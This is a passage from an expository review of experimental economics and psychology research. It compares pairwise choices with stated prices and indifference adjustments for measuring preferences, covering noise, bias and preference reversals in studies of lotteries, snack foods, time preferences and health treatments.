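Twenty-four participants came to a laboratory at the University of York on five different days. They saw 28 pairs of lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £30 and £40. On three occasions they went through all the pairs and said which lottery they preferred, or that they had no preference. They also priced each of the 56 lotteries in three ways:

- For a bid, they stated the most they would pay. The highest bidder bought the lottery at the second-highest bid.
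- For an ask, they stated the least they would sell for. The lowest asker sold the lottery at the second-lowest ask.
- For a certainty equivalent, they stated a sum, and the researchers then drew another at random. Participants received the random sum if it was at least as high as their own, and played the lottery if it was lower.

At the end, the researchers picked one question at random and played it out for real. Participants earned £34 on average. In theory, participants do best by answering honestly in all three pricing tasks, because the price they pay or receive doesn't depend on the figure they give.

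Hey and colleagues couldn't observe true values, so they estimated them by fitting one utility function per person to all that person's choices and prices. They measured the noise in each method by the scatter around this function. To measure bias, they modelled stated prices as a linear function of true values, which allowed for people who consistently stated too much or too little. They found no significant bias in anyone's choices and treated choices as unbiased from then on.

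| Method | Noise, average standard deviation | Noise, median | Average understatement at stated prices of £0 and £40 | Chance of the right order, true gap £1 | The same, true gap £3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | £3.59 | £1.70 | none assumed | 72% | 96% |
| Certainty equivalent | £3.78 | £3.36 | −£0.32 and −£1.37 | 59% | 76% |
| Ask | £4.04 | £3.74 | £3.03 and −£1.20 | 61% | 78% |
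| Bid | £4.41 | £4.88 | £7.97 and £3.74 | 58% | 72% |

(The medians and the last two columns come from the paper's estimates for 22 individuals. The other two participants answered every question like perfect calculators of average payouts. The average for choices also leaves out one person whose estimated noise was almost £96,000, which means that the fitted utilities didn't predict that person's choices at all.)

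Choices had the least noise on average, a difference that was significant at the 5% level against bids but only at the 10% level against the other two methods. Bids were also badly biased downward, falling well below what the lotteries were worth to participants. Hey and colleagues concluded that economists might do better with pairwise choice, even though each answer seems to carry less information. They also argued that people understand a choice easily and have no reason to treat it as a bargaining game. For some individuals, however, one of the pricing methods worked better.

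The averages make the formats look more alike than they were for most people, because three participants with choice noise above £10 pull up the average for choices. Dividing each person's noise in certainty equivalents by their noise in choices gives a median ratio of about 2.1, and the ratio exceeds one for 15 of the 22. Comparing two lotteries requires subtracting one certainty equivalent from another, which raises the ratio to about 2.9 if their errors are independent. The Fisher information formulas then imply that one choice gives more information about the gap in value between the lotteries than two certainty equivalents do if the gap is below about 2.1 times the person's choice noise, or £3.50 for someone with median choice noise. However, a researcher can reuse certainty equivalents, and the 56 from one task give an estimate of the gap for 1,540 pairs.

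The table shows almost no average bias in certainty equivalents because individual biases cancelled out. At a stated price of £0, estimates of individual bias range from an overstatement of £8 to an understatement of nearly £12. Some of this spread is estimation error, since few lotteries are worth close to £0. Hey and colleagues used the average bias in their combined score for noise and bias, so their score for certainty equivalents is too favourable if the aim is to learn what one person values.

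Participants priced each lottery only once per method, so the noise in prices is measured as the distance from a fitted curve, not as the difference between two answers to the same question. If the utility function is wrong, the misfit counts as noise, and this misfit could be worse for prices than for choices. For instance, a model by Khaw and co-authors predicts that stated dollar values depend more on the size of the stakes than values inferred from choices do.

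In the 2009 journal version, Hey and colleagues also fitted a theory in which people distort probabilities. They again found that choices were generally the least noisy, but they more cautiously recommended using elicited preferences only in the context in which they were elicited.

### Seven tasks with online workers

Shah and colleagues tested more people on a wider range of questions. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid 20 cents per task. They randomly assigned each worker to compare items in pairs or to give each item a number. To compare the two groups, they converted the numbers into pairwise comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number.

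| Task | Items | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines for a product | 10 | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Judging the areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
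| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating image search results | 20 | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Five of the tasks have right answers, and an error in those means putting a pair in the wrong order. The tagline and search-result tasks have no right answers, so Shah and colleagues counted how often workers disagreed. Differences in taste between workers therefore add to the error rate in both formats, even if no worker would ever change their mind. These two tasks are the closest to preferences, and they show some of the smaller differences between the formats.

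The experiments tested comparisons against scores for single items, and didn't test adjusting one item until it matched another. Each pair of scores therefore contains two errors. If one score were as noisy as one comparison, errors were independent, and all pairs in a task were equally far apart, subtracting two scores would produce more errors than comparing directly. The error rate would rise from 6% to about 14% for circles, from 17% to 25% for distances and from 29% to 35% for taglines. The actual rates for scores were 18%, 46% and 31%. Having two errors instead of one could therefore explain most of the difference for circles. Tagline scores did better than this benchmark, and distance scores did far worse. A worker may well know which of two pairs of cities is further apart without having any idea how many miles separate either pair.

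Workers finished every task faster when they compared items than when they scored them, but Shah and colleagues don't report how many pairs they showed workers. If each circle appeared in only one pair, workers made about 12 comparisons in 98 seconds. Each comparison would then have taken about 8 seconds, slightly longer than the 7 seconds for each score.

The paper's analysis allows a better estimate for three tasks. Shah and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model to the comparisons of spelling, distances and piano notes, which requires enough comparisons to link all the items, so at least 15 for the 16 distances. If every worker saw the same pairs, a comparison took at most 6 seconds for distances, 7 for notes and 21 for spelling, while a score took 19, 13 and 66 seconds. Comparing was therefore probably faster per answer in these tasks too. But the workers who compared spelling can hardly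 have counted the mistakes in two paragraphs in a third of the time that others took to count them in one. Many probably skimmed, which would fit their error rate of 40%.

Errors in the order of two items don't show how well each format measures size, so for the same three tasks Shah and colleagues drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the value of every item from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1. For distances, the average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores; for notes, it was 0.44 and 0.51; and for spelling, 0.36 and 0.35. Comparisons gave a more accurate ranking in all three tasks.

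The rescaling helps comparisons because it supplies the unit and zero point they lack. Someone who knows the shortest and longest distances in advance can rescale the results this way, but a researcher who wants to know what a shorter commute is worth usually has no such endpoints.

### Ratings and prices as predictors of choices

Scores and choices can differ because of noise (random variation in answers) or because a rating scale is too coarse to show a slight preference. In *Task Sensitivity and Noise* (2023), Evangelidis separates these two causes. In simulations and experiments, he found that more people preferred the better option when they chose than when they rated. This was typically because choices responded more to differences in value, and sometimes also because ratings were noisier. The difference depended on how fine the rating scale was, what the rating measured, how much the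 options differed in value, and whether people saw them together or one at a time.

In principle, an adjustment in euros avoids the problem of a coarse scale, since the tenant can say 1,007. But a fine scale only helps if people use it precisely, and a study of snack foods suggests that they may not.

Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, asked people to value foods one at a time and then choose between pairs of them. They randomly assigned participants to one of three valuation tasks, all with the same scale from 0 to 4. One group rated how much they would like each food, with no payment for accuracy. A second group gave the same ratings but might receive the higher-rated of two randomly chosen foods. The third group stated their willingness to pay in dollars, under rules much like those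 for certainty equivalents at York.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory, with 144 foods, 300 choices per person and about 60 people per group. The second took place online, with 80 foods, 200 choices and 65 to 72 people per group. The table shows how often people chose the food they had valued more highly, where guessing would give 50%:

| Valuation task | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
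| Rating without payment | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Rating with payment in food | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| Willingness to pay | 71.8% | 71.3% |

In the laboratory, willingness to pay predicted choices significantly worse than either kind of rating. Online, the difference was small and not significant, although it became significant when Hascher and colleagues left out pairs that a participant had valued equally.

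They suggest that dollar answers did worse because people used a smaller part of the scale for them. In the laboratory, the variance of one person's answers averaged 0.45 for willingness to pay and 1.35 for unpaid ratings. A narrower range causes wrong predictions only if the random errors don't shrink as well, since halving every figure leaves the order unchanged. If a participant values two foods at $1.00 and $1.20 and her answers vary by 30 cents, she will often give the higher figure to the food she values less.

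As a check, Hascher and colleagues dropped all pairs whose values differed by 0.5 or less, meaning 50 cents or half a rating point. In the laboratory, this reduced the difference between unpaid ratings and willingness to pay from 6.6 to 2.5 percentage points. However, 50 cents is about three quarters of a standard deviation of the typical participant's dollar answers, while half a point is less than half a standard deviation of the ratings. The rule therefore removes more of the difficult pairs from the willingness-to-pay group, which accounts for some of the reduction.

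Accuracy here means correctly predicting which food someone will choose. Ratings can't predict whether someone will buy a food at $1.50, and Hascher and colleagues note that researchers may prefer willingness to pay for this reason. They also valued each food by itself, so every prediction contained two separate errors. They didn't use a direct adjustment between two foods, in which people say how much money would have to be added to the less attractive food to make it as good as the other.

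Stating a price took slightly longer than giving a rating. In the laboratory, people looked at each food for two seconds before answering, then took about 1.5 seconds to give an unpaid rating and 0.4 seconds longer to state a price. Online, ratings took about 4.0 seconds and prices about 4.5. People can evidently state an amount of money very quickly if they have a slider and have already priced dozens of other snacks.

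### Does payment make valuations more careful?

Many economists pay participants according to their answers to give them a reason to answer carefully. The food experiments can test whether this improves accuracy, because their two rating groups answered the same question and differed only in payment. Payment made no significant difference, and the unpaid ratings were slightly more accurate in both experiments. Hascher and colleagues recruited enough people for the laboratory experiment to detect a difference of about four percentage points, so payment could still have a smaller benefit.

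The willingness-to-pay group answered a different question from the raters and, unlike them, was paid for accuracy. Without a group that stated prices but wasn't paid for accuracy, the experiments can't show whether payment improves prices. Confusion about the payment rule could be part of the problem. In the laboratory, the researchers tried to prevent it by explaining each price as the switching point in a list of 401 choices between the food and a sum of money, while online they used the standard instructions. Prices did worse relative to ratings in the laboratory, where the explanation was clearer, though the foods and the setting also differed.

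Another difficulty is that these payment rules hardly punish mistakes. Suppose a food is worth $2 to a participant, she states $2.50, and every price from $0 to $4 is equally likely. She loses only if the price falls between $2 and $2.50, which happens one time in eight, and then she overpays by 25 cents on average. The expected cost of the mistake is therefore about 3 cents. In the laboratory experiment, each food had only a one in 288 chance of determining a participant's payment, which reduced the expected cost to about a hundredth of a cent.

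A wrong choice costs a participant more than an equally large error in an indifference adjustment. If she picks a food worth $2 to her over one worth $2.50, she loses the full 50 cents whenever that choice counts. At York, when the highest prize was £40, overstating a certainty equivalent by £4 cost about 20 pence, while picking the worse of two lotteries that differed by £4 cost £4. People therefore have less reason to be careful with adjustments than with choices, even when both are paid.

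Hascher and colleagues doubt that weak incentives explain the poor predictions, because unpaid ratings predicted better and people took longer over prices. This suggests that the participants didn't simply lose interest. But a rating may need less thought than a price, so a lack of incentives could affect it less. At York, people bid too low even in real auctions where honest bidding was the best strategy.

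### Adjusting a later payment to match an earlier one

Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, tested a more direct adjustment. They asked participants what future sum would be as attractive as $300 immediately. They also had participants choose between $300 now and various later sums, using either a fixed choice list or a staircase, a form of adaptive comparison. In the first of two studies, half the participants answered only about gains and half only about losses. In the second, everyone answered about both.

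To put the answers on one scale, the researchers used the hyperbolic model of discounting:

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

Here $V$ is the present value of a sum $A$ that arrives after $D$ years, and a higher $k$ means less patience. If $600 in one year is as good as $300 now, $k$ is 1.

Their second study is the easier one to compare across formats. Its 276 participants, all from Mechanical Turk, considered delays of six months, one year and ten years. Each of them filled in six blanks or made about 60 choices:

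| | Adjustment | Choice list | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for the whole survey | 6.3 min | 7.8 min | 10.6 min |
| Participants who dropped out | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Inconsistent first answers, gains | 0% | 2% | 13% |
| Average fit of the hyperbolic model ($r^2$), gains | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Average correlation with 19 outcomes, gains | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Adjustments were the quickest way to obtain an indifference point, but each one took longer than a single choice. The survey times include many other questions that were the same for everyone. If these took five minutes, an adjustment took 13 seconds, a row in the choice list about 3 seconds and a staircase question 5 to 6 seconds. Even if the other questions had taken no time, an adjustment would have taken only about eight times as long as a row in the list.

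The better fit of the adjustments doesn't necessarily mean they contained less noise. With choice lists, the researchers used the midpoint between two rows, which in their first study could be as far apart as $475 and $900. Adjustments avoid this rounding. Someone could also fill in all the blanks using a simple rule, such as adding $100 for each year, and be very consistent without thinking about how much the delay bothers them.

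The inconsistency figures aren't quite comparable either. A participant with three blanks for gains was counted as inconsistent if the sums both rose and fell as the delay increased. Someone with a choice list could also be inconsistent by switching back and forth within the list, and a longer series gives more opportunities for mistakes.

Hardisty and colleagues therefore examined whether the answers predicted behaviour. The outcomes in the second study included smoking, exercise, savings, credit card debt and a final choice between a $100 gift certificate now and a $200 one in a year. The researchers honoured that choice for one participant. Choice-based measures generally predicted the outcomes better than adjustments did. For gains, the correlation with paying off credit cards in full was 0.12 for adjustments, 0.25 for choice lists and 0.52 for staircases. But adjustments predicted the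 choice between gift certificates as well as the other methods did, with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.38 for choice lists and 0.37 for staircases.

With about 92 people per group, any single correlation could easily be off by 0.1, so the averages are more trustworthy. If all three formats measured the same trait and differed only in random error, correlations of 0.11 for adjustments and 0.18 for choices would mean that the trait's share of the variation in answers was a bit over a third as large for adjustments. But the formats may also differ in other ways. Hardisty and colleagues point out that choices may predict other choices better simply because the tasks are alike.

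In the first study, with 316 people after exclusions, choices also predicted better than adjustments, but less consistently. For gains, the correlation with taking $100 now over $200 in a year was 0.07 for adjustments, 0.32 for staircases and 0.68 for choice lists. The same choice lists had no correlation with smoking, while the correlation for staircases was 0.40.

A weakness of choice lists is that the amounts listed can influence the answers. In the first study, the largest amount was $85,000, and the median $k$ for gains was 1.59 with lists and 0.75 with adjustments. In the second, the largest amount was $10,000, and the medians were 0.82 with lists and 1.74 with adjustments. Hardisty and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the smaller range.

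The participants also differed, with 25% taking the immediate $100 in the first study and 70% in the second. Like these real choices, the adjustments showed less patience in the second study, while the choice lists showed more. So adjustments may have captured the difference between the two groups better, even though they were worse at predicting which individuals were impatient. However, this is only one pair of groups, and the second study also used gift certificates instead of cash.

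Suggestion affected people's adjustments. In the first study, everyone answered both formats in random order, and people who saw the choices first stated significantly higher future sums. The researchers therefore relied mostly on the format each person answered first.

A question that asks for more than a choice can also predict decisions better. *On Measuring Time Preferences* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2013) compared choice lists with a task in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later payment. The two methods did equally well on the data used to fit them, but the budget task was significantly better at predicting new decisions. People doing this task pick their favourite split instead of making two options equally good, so it isn't an adjustment. The result still shows that a more detailed answer isn't always too noisy to be useful.

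### Measuring the noise in a direct adjustment

Adjustments are at a disadvantage in the York and snack experiments, because comparing two options by their prices combines the errors in both prices. An answer to the time-preference question contains only one error, but Hardisty and colleagues didn't ask the question twice, so their data don't show how much of the variation between people was noise.

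The York estimates suggest roughly how much this matters. If adjusting one lottery directly against another were as noisy as stating one certainty equivalent, the noise ratio would be about 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the gap at which an adjustment becomes more informative than a choice would fall from about £3.50 to £2.75. But a direct adjustment might well be noisier than that, because the participant has to consider two lotteries and an amount of money at once.

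A researcher could measure the noise ratio by having the same person repeatedly adjust and compare the same pairs. If the person adjusts 50 pairs twice each, the differences between the two answers give the standard deviation of their noise to within about 10%. Measuring the noise in their choices equally well would take about 165 comparisons, even with amounts of money that put each pair about 1.6 units of noise from indifference. At York, each participant made only 84 choices, which also had to help determine their utility function. The noise ratios for individual participants are therefore rough, and the median is more informative.

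When a question is repeated, people may remember their earlier figure and give it again, which would make their adjustments seem more reliable than they are. Using many different options makes this less likely, and so does spreading the questions over several days, as Hey and colleagues did. Spreading them out would also reduce the influence of one format on the other that Hardisty and colleagues observed.

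## Experiments in which choosing and adjusting give opposite rankings

Repeating a question shows how much a person's answers vary, but not whether they centre on the right figure. If her adjustments are off by $b$ euros on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of $s$, the mean of $n$ independent answers has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

More answers reduce only the second term, the noise. For example, the tenant prefers flat A by 20 euros a month. If naming a rent makes her undervalue A by 60 euros on average, with the usual noise of 100 euros, a single adjustment implies the wrong ranking 66% of the time, and the average of 25 adjustments implies it 98% of the time. Once three answers are averaged, the bias contributes more to the squared error than the noise does.

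Comparing formats only by variance or Fisher information does not reveal this problem. Researchers can't measure $b$ directly, but they can check whether the same people rank two options in opposite orders when choosing and when adjusting. If these preference reversals go mostly in one direction, procedure invariance has failed, and more data will only increase the statistical certainty of each format's ranking without resolving the conflict between them.

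### Bets that people choose but price lower

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce such reversals. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both pay slightly less than $4 on average. (The literature calls them the P-bet and the dollar bet.)

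Participants first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and stated a price for each, either the least they would sell it for or the most they would pay to play it. Someone who chooses the safer bet should also give it the higher price, but many people didn't:

| Experiment | Price requested | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
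|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Selling | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Buying | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, real bets | Selling | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, people who chose the safer bet contradicted themselves 83% of the time, compared with 6% for those who chose the long shot. Selling prices averaged $3.56 above the bets' average payout for long shots and 7 cents below it for safer bets. When people gave buying prices instead, the prices were lower for both kinds of bet and the reversals were less lopsided.

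Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether noise alone could explain the results. In their model, people truly prefer the safer bet with probability $p$, an error flips the choice with probability $r$, and an error flips the order of the two prices with probability $s$. The difference between the rates of the two kinds of reversal is then $(2p-1)(s-r)$. Noise can therefore make one kind more common than the other if most people share a preference and prices are noisier than choices. But to produce the 39-point difference in the first experiment with error rates of at most one half, people would have to choose the safer bet at least 89% of the time, and they chose it only 51% of the time.

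The participants also did not seem indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and those who chose the safer bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when their prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to see which features affected people's choices and prices. The difference between the possible losses correlated 0.82 with the number of people who chose the safer bet, but had no comparable effect on prices. The ratio of the possible winnings correlated 0.55 with the number who priced the long shot higher, but had almost no correlation with choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people pricing an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds.

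In the third experiment, the researchers coached each participant individually, asked every question three times, reminded him of his earlier answers and used only the last one. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they chose the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. The researchers then tried to talk 11 of them out of these reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only when the experimenter showed how he could take their points by selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safer bet they preferred, and buying that back for less. Two refused to change anything.

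### Real money and practice

Many economists suspected that careless answers or poor incentives were to blame. Grether and Plott tested these and other possible explanations with similar bets in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). When participants received a fixed payment, 56% of those who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher. When they played for real money, 70% did. Among those who chose the long shot, only 11% and 13%, respectively, priced the safer bet higher.

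Incentives hardly changed how often people reversed. The predicted reversals made up 27% of all choices without incentives and 25% with them. The figures above are often taken to mean that incentives make reversals more common, but people also chose the safer bet less often when they played for money, in 36% of cases instead of 49%.

Experience with gambling didn't eliminate reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test with casino patrons in Las Vegas and again found reversals, both for bets that lose money on average and for bets that gain it. Practice with feedback may be more effective. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) studied repetition, feedback and incentives inside and outside markets and, according to Collins and James (2015), reduced the number of reversals. Such practice is hard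 to provide when the question is about a new medical treatment or an endangered species.

### Matched options that people don't treat as equal

The disagreement also occurs without bets. In an earlier study by Slovic, people adjusted one feature until two options seemed equally good, and later chose between the options they had matched. If their matches had been off only by random error, their choices should have split about evenly. Instead, most people picked the option that was better on the more important feature.

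Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, followed this up with separate groups for choosing and matching. One of their problems concerned two road safety programmes in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents:

| | Deaths a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

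About two thirds of those who chose between the programmes favoured X. Other respondents saw the same table with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who fills in $40 million for X, for example, must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. Only 4% of this group gave an amount that implied a preference for X.

X saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people's choices suggest that they think a life is worth at least that much, but hardly anyone's adjustments do. No plausible amount of response noise would explain the difference.

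### Which feature gets the extra weight

Tversky and colleagues explained the pattern by prominence, meaning that the most important feature counts for more in choosing than in adjusting. A person can choose by finding one reason to prefer an option, and an advantage on the most important feature is easy to find and defend. Filling in a missing cost requires her to decide how much money offsets a number of deaths, so she gives the less important feature more attention.

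If this is right, the effect should depend on what the task requires, even when the options stay the same. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option with the better main feature more often when they chose or judged the strength of their preference than when they matched options or stated money values. Ratings fell in between. A researcher therefore can't expect to avoid the prominence effect by adding a question about strength of preference to a pairwise comparison.

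Another explanation is scale compatibility: a feature gets more weight when the answer is in the same units. A price is in dollars, so the possible winnings get too much weight and long shots get high prices. Researchers can test this by changing the units. As Pinto-Prades and colleagues recount, Butler and Loomes (2007) asked people what chance of winning a larger prize would be as good as each bet. These adjustments favoured the safer bet more than choices did, which reversed the usual pattern.

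The two explanations make opposite predictions when people adjust the feature they care about most. Fischer and Hawkins compared choosing with price matching for apartments that differed in price and distance from a university campus, with price as the more important feature. Scale compatibility implies that the cheaper apartment should do better in matching, because the answer is a price, while prominence implies that it should do better in choice. People preferred the cheaper apartment 55% of the time in choice and 31% in matching, so prominence seems to have had the stronger effect.

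For bets, however, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) found no discrepancy when people matched the probability of winning, which they regarded as the more important feature. The researchers suggested that the two effects were equally strong and cancelled out. They may be right, but two opposing effects of unknown size can explain almost any result, including the absence of a discrepancy. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to estimate each effect in one set of problems and use the estimates to predict the results in another.

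### Choices that go in circles, or prices that are too high

A reversal could also mean that a person's preferences are intransitive, with no consistent order for the adjustment to recover. Regret theory allows intransitive preferences because it assumes people care about how an outcome compares with what they would have got from the other option. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated intransitivity from mispricing by adding a sure sum as a third option to each pair of bets.

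Suppose a participant chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. The researchers also have her choose between each bet and $5 for sure:

| Her choices against $5 | What they imply | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet | Her choices go in a circle | 10% |
| Takes $5 over either bet | She overpriced the long shot | 66% |
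| Takes either bet over $5 | She underpriced the safer bet | 6% |
| Takes the safer bet over $5, and $5 over the long shot | She mispriced both | 18% |

Of the reversals in which the sure sum lay between the two prices, 84% involved an overpriced long shot, as scale compatibility predicts.

The usual way of paying participants, a rule based on random offers, may give people who don't obey expected utility theory a reason to state a price other than their true one. To address this objection, Tversky and colleagues had some participants in the same study play whichever bet they had priced higher, so that only the order of their prices mattered, but reversals remained common.

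They also found the effect with delayed payments, which involve no gambling. People chose a smaller, earlier payment over a larger, later one about three quarters of the time, but they priced the later one higher about as often. This again is consistent with people giving too much weight to amounts of money when they set a price.

### Imprecise preferences

Pinto-Prades and colleagues describe an account in which people have only a rough idea of what an option is worth. Suppose a person is truly indifferent between an 80% chance of €20 and a 20% chance of €90, and gives prices between €10 and €16 for the first and between €12 and €30 for the second. The second range extends higher because, as in Shubatt and Yang's model, there is more room for high answers when the prize is large and unlikely.

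If every price within each range is equally likely, she prices the long shot higher 93% of the time. If she then chooses by tossing a coin, she chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher in 46% of cases, and makes the opposite reversal in 4%. These figures are close to the 42.5% and 3.1% in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, even though she has no preference between the bets.

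Averaging her prices wouldn't help, because they centre on €13 and €21, so imprecision of this kind causes bias as well as noise. It also predicts Butler and Loomes's result. When people answer with a chance of winning a larger prize, the safer bet has the wider range, since its equivalent chance could be anywhere up to 80% while the long shot's can't exceed 20%. Changing the units therefore doesn't distinguish imprecision from scale compatibility.

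Repeating the choice can test whether indifference explains the reversals. The indifferent person in the example would choose each bet about half the time. Indifference can't be the whole explanation if people who consistently choose the safer bet still give the long shot a higher price, or if people who consistently choose the long shot still give the safer bet a higher value when they answer with a probability.

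### Reversals in health

Sumner and Nease's migraine questions produced a reversal between matching and choice. According to Sánchez Martínez and colleagues, most people chose the longer life with ten migraine days a month over the shorter one with four. But in the matching question, most put the indifference point below ten days, which implies that they preferred the shorter life. Scale compatibility could explain the reversal, because people answered in migraine days and apparently gave migraines more weight. Prominence could also explain it, if most people consider length of life more important.

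Pinto-Prades and colleagues tested both imprecision and the role of the task with 250 students in Murcia. The students imagined that they would die within days without treatment. In one pair, treatment C gave an 80% chance of living in a poor state of health, and treatment D a 20% chance of living in a much better one. Both otherwise led to immediate death. The students chose between C and D. For each treatment, the researchers also found the chance of full health, with death otherwise, that the students considered equally good. The students did every task three times.

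All the adjustments consisted of yes-or-no choices, but the researchers presented them to the five groups in different ways. Three groups could easily see that the questions about one treatment formed a series, because the questions came one after another or appeared together in a list. For the other two groups, the researchers mixed questions about different treatments, which hid the purpose of the series.

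Even in the third round, students whose series was visible made 54 reversals in which the adjustments favoured the safer treatment but the choice didn't, and only one in the opposite direction. Students whose series was hidden made 15 and 6, respectively. These counts include a second pair of treatments, for which reversals were less common.

The students' answers over all three rounds also show how often people with a stable choice reversed. For the pair C and D, the shares were:

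| Choices between C and D | Reversed, visible series | Reversed, hidden series |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment all three times | 24% (27 of 113) | 9% (7 of 78) |
| Same treatment twice | 46% (17 of 37) | 23% (5 of 22) |

Reversals were weaker among people with more consistent choices, as the imprecision account predicts. But they didn't disappear, and all 34 reversals in the first row went in the same direction, so imprecision explains at most part of the pattern. It may explain less than the table suggests, because people also choose more consistently when they prefer one option more strongly, and a larger bias is then needed to reverse their ranking in the adjustments.

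Fischer, Carmon and colleagues argued in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) that people give the most important feature more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. The difference between visible and hidden series supports this argument, because a visible series of choices looks like an attempt to make two options equal, so people may treat it as an adjustment. The visible series did not remove the reversals, so avoiding a request for a number is not enough to remove them. Another possible explanation is that a visible series draws attention to the probability that changes from one question to the next. The list, which showed all nine probabilities together, produced the most reversals, with 38% of its users reversing for C and D.

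### Is choice the truer format?

All these explanations assume that the person has a preference and that at least one format distorts it. A more radical view is that people construct many of their preferences while answering, from whatever the question makes easy to use. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants said that he picked the surer bet when he saw both, but viewed the long shot differently when it "wasn't being compared with something".

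If preferences are constructed, irrelevant details should affect the answers, and hiding the purpose of a series evidently did. If people instead gradually discover a stable preference, the two formats should converge with practice, and such details should stop affecting the answers in either. In Murcia, the share of reversals fell from 29% in the first round to 16% in the second and third. That could mean that students had worked out what they wanted, or only that they had settled on a way of answering.

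The sure-sum experiment provides the strongest evidence in favor of choices. Choices contradicted one another in only 10% of the reversals studied, while prices for long shots usually contradicted the same person's choices between the bet and cash. Adjustments made in money also conflict with adjustments made in probability. Choices also resemble the decision itself, which is an advantage for a researcher who wants to predict what people will pick.

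But consistency doesn't prove that choices reflect what people value. A respondent who always picks the road safety programme with fewer deaths will never contradict herself, yet her answers imply that she would spend any sum to save one more life. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also judged prices against choices. They called a person's price for a bet too high when the person then chose a sum smaller than that price over the bet. This test shows where prices and choices disagree, but it doesn't prove which is wrong.

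It would help to know which answer people keep once they notice the contradiction. Lichtenstein and Slovic persuaded nine of 11 participants to change an answer, but don't report whether those nine changed their choices or their prices. The evidence therefore justifies distrusting money prices for long shots, but not trusting choices over adjustments in general, especially when a government wants to know how much money people think a reduction in deaths is worth.

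### Ways to reduce the disagreement

One remedy is to have people adjust each feature in turn. Suppose a minute of commuting is truly worth 12 euros a month to the tenant, but whichever feature she adjusts gets 20% too much weight. When she adjusts the rent, her answers imply 10 euros a minute, and when she adjusts the commute, they imply 14.40. The square root of the product of these figures is 12, so the biases cancel.

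The two distortions cancel exactly only if they are equally strong, which the researcher can't assume. But if they go in opposite directions, the two answers still give a range that contains the true value. The 30 minutes that flat A saves are worth 300 euros at the lower rate and 432 at the higher one. If A costs 200 euros more than B, she prefers A at either rate. If A costs 360 euros more, the ranking depends on which feature she adjusted, and the researcher shouldn't report a ranking without further evidence.

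This method uses only adjustments, so it can't correct the prominence effect in choices. In the apartment experiment, matching and choice disagreed in the opposite direction from what scale compatibility predicts, so removing that bias from the matching answers would have made the disagreement larger.

Pinto-Prades and colleagues recommend reaching indifference through a hidden series of choices. Their adaptive version kept the number of questions low. The non-adaptive version asked all nine questions about each treatment in mixed order, and in the first round 19 of 50 students gave answers too inconsistent to yield an indifference point for both treatments in a pair.

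Hidden series bring adjustments closer to choices, which is an improvement only if the choices are sound. If people pick whatever is better on the most important feature, a hidden series will reproduce that bias in the indifference point. A researcher who doubts both formats can show respondents their contradictory answers and ask them to reconsider, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did. To avoid steering them, the interviewer should explain what each answer implies, let them change either one or neither, and record which they change. In the road safety problem, the interviewer would tell respondents who chose X that they had approved about $614,000 for each life saved, and tell those whose figures favoured Y that they had turned down saving 70 lives at that price.

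## Surveys that value public goods and health

As with road safety, governments regularly have to decide what to spend on things like protecting a wetland or a drug that relieves pain. Market prices rarely show what people think these are worth, so researchers survey the public. In environmental economics, most researchers have switched from asking people to name an amount to asking them to say yes or no to one stated price. In health, many national surveys use indifference adjustments and add pairwise comparisons.

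### One wetland, two formats

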